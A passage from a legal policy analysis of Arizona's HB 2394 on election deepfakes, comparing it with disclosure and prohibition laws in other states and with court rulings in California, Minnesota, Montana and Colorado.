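Kolodin told the House committee that his bill covered only fakes that were neither disclosed nor obvious, but the enacted text joins the two conditions with "either", so a fake has to meet only one. This looks like a slip with negatives, in which "neither labelled nor obvious" became "not labelled or not obvious". It wasn't a late change, since the Arizona Daily Star already described the two conditions with an "or" in January 2024.

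The law's definition of a digital impersonation reduces some of the harm to free speech, because it excludes any fake that wouldn't convince a reasonable viewer, labeled or not.

| Type of fake | Kolodin's description | The "either" clause alone | The statute as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing, no label | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Convincing, clear label | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
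| Obvious, no label | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Obvious, clear label | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The unclear case depends on whether the judge considers the label when asking if reasonable viewers would believe the recording. If so, a clear label should defeat the claim. If the judge looks at the recording alone, the label matters less, though a maker who added one can still cite it as evidence that they didn't intend to deceive.

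That last defence isn't available to someone who reposts another person's fake. Suppose a newspaper publishes a convincing deepfake with the word "FAKE" across it to debunk it. The original maker did intend to deceive, and the recording itself may not look obviously fake, so on a literal reading the candidate could sue the newspaper. A judge would probably find a way to reject such a claim, with help from the instruction to interpret the law narrowly. But that instruction is most useful where the wording is vague, and "either" isn't vague. Legislators could bring the statute into line with Kolodin's description by changing "either" to "both".

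## How does his approach compare with other states' laws?

Most states with election deepfake laws have disclosure laws, which allow a deepfake if it carries a label saying that AI was used. A few have prohibition laws, which ban certain deepfakes even with a label. By the end of 2024, twenty states had laws on election deepfakes, and two of them had prohibition laws, according to the Free Speech Center's *Political Deepfakes and Elections*. HB 2394 neither bans anything nor requires a label.

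Kolodin has said little about other states' laws by name. In May 2024, a reporter, Fischer, compared HB 2394 with laws in Oregon, Utah, Texas and Minnesota, but Kolodin said only that he had deliberately chosen a lighter touch. He dealt directly with SB 1359, Arizona's own disclosure law, because he voted for it. He doesn't appear to have commented on the Colorado or California laws, so any contrast with those is an inference from his general views.

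### What each law forbids

A month after Hobbs signed HB 2394, Wangen's *Survey of deep fake and synthetic media legislation* (2024) described most of these laws for a committee of Wyoming legislators. California passed its two laws that September.

| Law | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Penalty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2394 | Convincing deepfakes published without consent | The person depicted | Court declaration |
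| Arizona SB 1359 | Unlabelled deepfakes meant to injure a candidate, within 90 days of an election | Election officials | $10 a day for 15 days, then $25 a day |
| Oregon | Unlabelled AI media in campaign communications | Secretary of state | Up to $1,000 |
| Utah | Unlabelled AI media from campaigns, parties and committees | The person depicted | Up to $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees |
| Colorado | Unlabelled deepfakes of candidates, within 60 days of a primary or 90 days of a general election | Hearing officer in the secretary of state's office | At least $100 plus 10% of the money spent on distribution |
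| Texas | Deepfake videos meant to injure a candidate or sway an election, within 30 days of the vote | Prosecutors | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota | Deepfakes made without consent for the same purposes, within 90 days of the vote | Prosecutors | Up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, or five years and $10,000 for repeat offenders |
| California AB 2839 | Deceptive election content, from 120 days before the vote | Anyone who receives it | Court orders and damages |
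| California AB 2655 | Large platforms that fail to block or label election deepfakes | Candidates and officials | Lawsuits against the platform |

SB 1359 is stricter than HB 2394 on paper, but the daily fines that replaced its original criminal penalty are small, going by the amounts Fischer reported. Someone who ran an unlabelled deepfake for the last two weeks of a campaign would owe $140. If they had spent $50,000 distributing it, they would owe at least $5,100 under Colorado's formula.

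SB 1359 also applies only to a person who both creates and distributes the deepfake, according to the enacted text published by the Arizona State Senate. Someone who reposts another person's fake does not have to label it. Under HB 2394, a candidate can sue whoever published the fake. This difference matters because a repost often reaches far more people than the original.

Texas passed its ban in 2019, after a slowed-down clip made Nancy Pelosi appear drunk. HB 2394 wouldn't have covered that video because the footage was real. The Free Speech Center counted no criminal prosecutions over political deepfakes anywhere in 2024, though the Texas and Minnesota penalties look severe. Minnesota's law also lets a court issue an order against someone about to publish a deepfake, the kind of advance restraint that American courts most dislike.

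### California's laws in court

California's two laws grew out of a mock advertisement that Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted in July 2024. In it, an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". The title included the word "parody", but Elon Musk reposted the video without that warning, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and he signed both laws in September. Kolodin had warned that spring that politicians would try to outlaw whatever made them look silly, and California's response comes close to what he described.

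Kohls sued the same day. Two weeks later, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked AB 2839 in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but said the state had to protect it by the least restrictive means. He wrote that counter-speech would be less restrictive, and that candidates could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. He also thought labelling rules might survive if legislators drew them narrowly enough.

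Mendez made his decision final in August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). He objected that AB 2839 punished deepfakes that might harm a candidate but not flattering ones, and that it let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue over it. He found the phrase "electoral prospects" too vague, because a fake that offends some voters may please others. He also wrote that a compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke". He held the whole law unconstitutional, but his order protects only Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, from California's enforcement of it.

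AB 2655 failed for a different reason. The same court ruled in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez (2025) left the free-speech objections undecided for now. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

Much of this reasoning supports Kolodin's design. HB 2394 lets only the person depicted sue, covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, and does not require labels or regulate platforms. Mendez suggested that California could have limited lawsuits to candidates who were actually harmed. HB 2394 does this only in part, because a candidate in an election season can get a ruling without proving harm.

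But Mendez's 2024 order also quoted Justice Samuel Alito's warning that it is "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth". A judge who declares a video fake does something close to that. Kolodin could answer with his distinction between impersonation and false claims.

In 2025, Mendez considered milder measures, including fact-checking, public education and X's Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to posts. None of these makes a speaker answer a lawsuit, so a court that followed his reasoning closely might decide that even a declaration restricts speech more than necessary. No court appears to have ruled on whether a law like HB 2394 is constitutional.

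### Montana and Minnesota

SB 1359 may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than HB 2394. It focuses on injury to a candidate's reputation, which is much the same one-sidedness that Mendez criticised in AB 2839. Its exemption for satire helps its case, since satirists don't have to label their work to qualify.

Disclosure laws also look less secure since the Montana decision of September 2026. Montana required labels on deepfakes in campaign material, and Judge Susan Watters sided with a political action committee accused of breaking that law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Her ruling stops enforcement against a former state legislator and his committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*), but it could encourage others to leave labels off. Ambarian (2026) wrote in *Judge restricts enforcement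 of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* that voters might see more AI in advertisements before the midterms.

Minnesota's ban is still in force, but the courts haven't decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls challenged it together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's repost. In February, the Eighth Circuit rejected their request for a preliminary injunction in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026). Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Kohls lacked standing because he hadn't shown that the law threatened him. He had labelled his video a parody and included a disclaimer about digital editing, as Reason (2026) noted.

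In March, the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents them, argued that the statute's test is only how realistic a video is, with no exception for labels in a title. The panel's reading helps Kohls in one sense, because he can't be prosecuted for that video. It also makes Minnesota's ban work more like a disclosure law, at least when the label makes clear that the video is a joke. The institute's page on the case, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), lists it as open.

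Musk's company X has also challenged the law. In December 2025, a judge refused to rule for X early because it hadn't shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. X amended its complaint, and the state asked the judge to dismiss that version too (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

The Minnesota case also produced an odd argument for counter-speech. One of the state's expert witnesses used ChatGPT to help write his statement, which cited articles that didn't exist. Frank Bednarz, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that exposing the errors proved true speech could defeat AI fabrications. The episode proves less than that, because Bednarz was a paid opponent with time to check every citation, and the judge had to listen to him. Voters watching a video on their phones don't have those advantages, though a declaration would help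 them a little.

### The 2026 midterms

By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes even with a label. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) described differences within each group. Louisiana's disclosure law carries up to two years in prison but doesn't protect candidates for federal office. Maryland's new ban carries up to five years, but prosecutors must prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition.

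By early September, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, and about seven in ten had no label disclosing it. Many of the unlabeled ads may have been lawful, because the count includes ads that used AI without impersonating anyone.

A complaint by Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, tested that state's disclosure law. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, had made a video attacking Proposition NN, a tax measure she had sponsored. In it, an AI version of Kipp worked as a grocery cashier and refused to give a customer change. A small label appeared for about three seconds: "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" Kipp filed her complaint on 5 August, exactly 90 days before the election, according to Wilson (2026), in *State Senator Tests Colorado’s ‘Deepfake Disclosure’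 Law*.

Colorado's Elections Division sided with the woman who filed the complaint, but she lost. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported on 25 November that hearing officer Macon Cowles agreed the label was too small and too brief, but dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire and parody. The statute doesn't define either word, so Cowles had to interpret them.

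Kipp would probably have lost under HB 2394 too, because it also excludes satire and few viewers would think a state senator had really taken a job at a checkout. But an Arizona judge would have had to rule on a request for a preliminary declaration within two court days. The Colorado decision came more than three months after the complaint and three weeks after voters had approved Proposition NN. Speed is an advantage of Kolodin's law over one that relies on officials to investigate, even for a candidate who loses the case, because they can move on sooner.

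### One labelled video under each law

In March 2026, Senate Republicans released a labelled AI video of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the US Senate in Texas. The table shows how each law would apply to the video if that law covered the race, counting back from the general election on 3 November. The last column shows how each would apply if the video had come out two weeks before the vote.

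| Law | Released in March | Released two weeks before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2394 | Declaration possible, but a fast one needs proof of something like irreparable harm | Fast declaration possible, though the label may defeat the claim |
| Arizona SB 1359 | No duty to label | Lawful if the label is clear and conspicuous |
| Oregon and Utah | Label required | Label required |
| Colorado | No duty to label | Lawful if the label is as large as the other captions |
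| Texas | No offence | Possible crime despite the label |
| Minnesota | No offence | Possible crime, unless the label stops reasonable people believing it |
| California AB 2839 | No claim | Anyone who received it could seek removal and damages |
| California AB 2655 | No duty on platforms | Platforms might have to block or label it |

Most state laws on election deepfakes apply only in the weeks or months before an election, so they don't cover a video released in March, even if people are still sharing it in the summer. HB 2394 sets no such time limit on permanent declarations, so in March Talarico would have had a better chance of a remedy under Kolodin's mild law than under the Texas or Minnesota bans.

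In October the order reverses, because the stricter laws could lead to a prosecution or a removal order, while HB 2394 could produce only a ruling that the video was fake, which viewers could already read on the video's label. Prosecutors in Texas would still have a difficult case, because a label is evidence that nobody meant to deceive. AB 2839 would have been the harshest, since a label protected satire and candidates' videos of themselves but not ordinary attack ads. A removal order would probably have worked, because a national party's campaigners are easy to identify, unlike the distant publishers Kolodin worried about.

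### Has any state copied HB 2394?

Kolodin offered his law as a model, but no other state appears to have adopted its declaration-only remedy. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) sorts state laws into labelling rules, bans and laws that give people rights over their own likeness. HB 2394 fits none of these groups. According to the firm, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue in most states to have the advertisement taken down, a remedy Kolodin chose to leave out.

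Another state could have copied the law unnoticed, because surveys like this one give each state only a line or two and the national count of 31 states has no category for declarations. Legislators elsewhere did at least know about the law, since Wangen included its full text in the Wyoming memo. The most similar law she described was Idaho's, which also lets candidates bring their own lawsuits. But Idaho allows damages and court orders, and treats a proper label as a defence.

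Linley Wilson and Claire Woynerowski of the law firm Holtzman Vogel think other states should follow Arizona. In *Don't California My Arizona*, they argue that Arizona's HB 2394 and SB 1359 protect candidates while leaving satire alone, and that California's laws failed because they did neither carefully. Their main example is a set of AI videos from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race that showed the candidate Spencer Pratt as Batman and as a Jedi. They say California's AB 2839 would arguably have covered such videos.

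Their comparison with California is sound, but they overstate the case for Arizona. They write that its laws are constitutional, although no court has considered either one. They also describe HB 2394 as covering a fake published without consent or without a clear warning, but a plaintiff has to prove lack of consent in every case. Nobody would mistake a man with a lightsaber for a news clip, so a realistic fake confession would better test whether Arizona protects candidates well enough.

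Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours stronger rules, doesn't think it is enough for candidates to answer a deepfake. "Counter speech is not an adequate remedy," he told the Los Angeles Times after Mendez's first ruling (*Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024). He said the problem with deepfakes wasn't that they make false claims. Kolodin takes a similar view, objecting to the impersonation rather than the falsehood, but he thinks a judge's ruling can make the candidate's answer believable.

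California's expert witness lent Weissman's side some support, testifying that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. If that's right, a ruling two days later will miss much of the audience, whereas a label reaches people along with the video. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, described in the Kansas Press Association article, warning labels made people less likely to believe the claims in misleading AI images. Labels that said only that AI had made the image did little to change whether people would share it. Nobody can yet measure how well Kolodin's remedy works in practice, because no candidate is known to have obtained a declaration.
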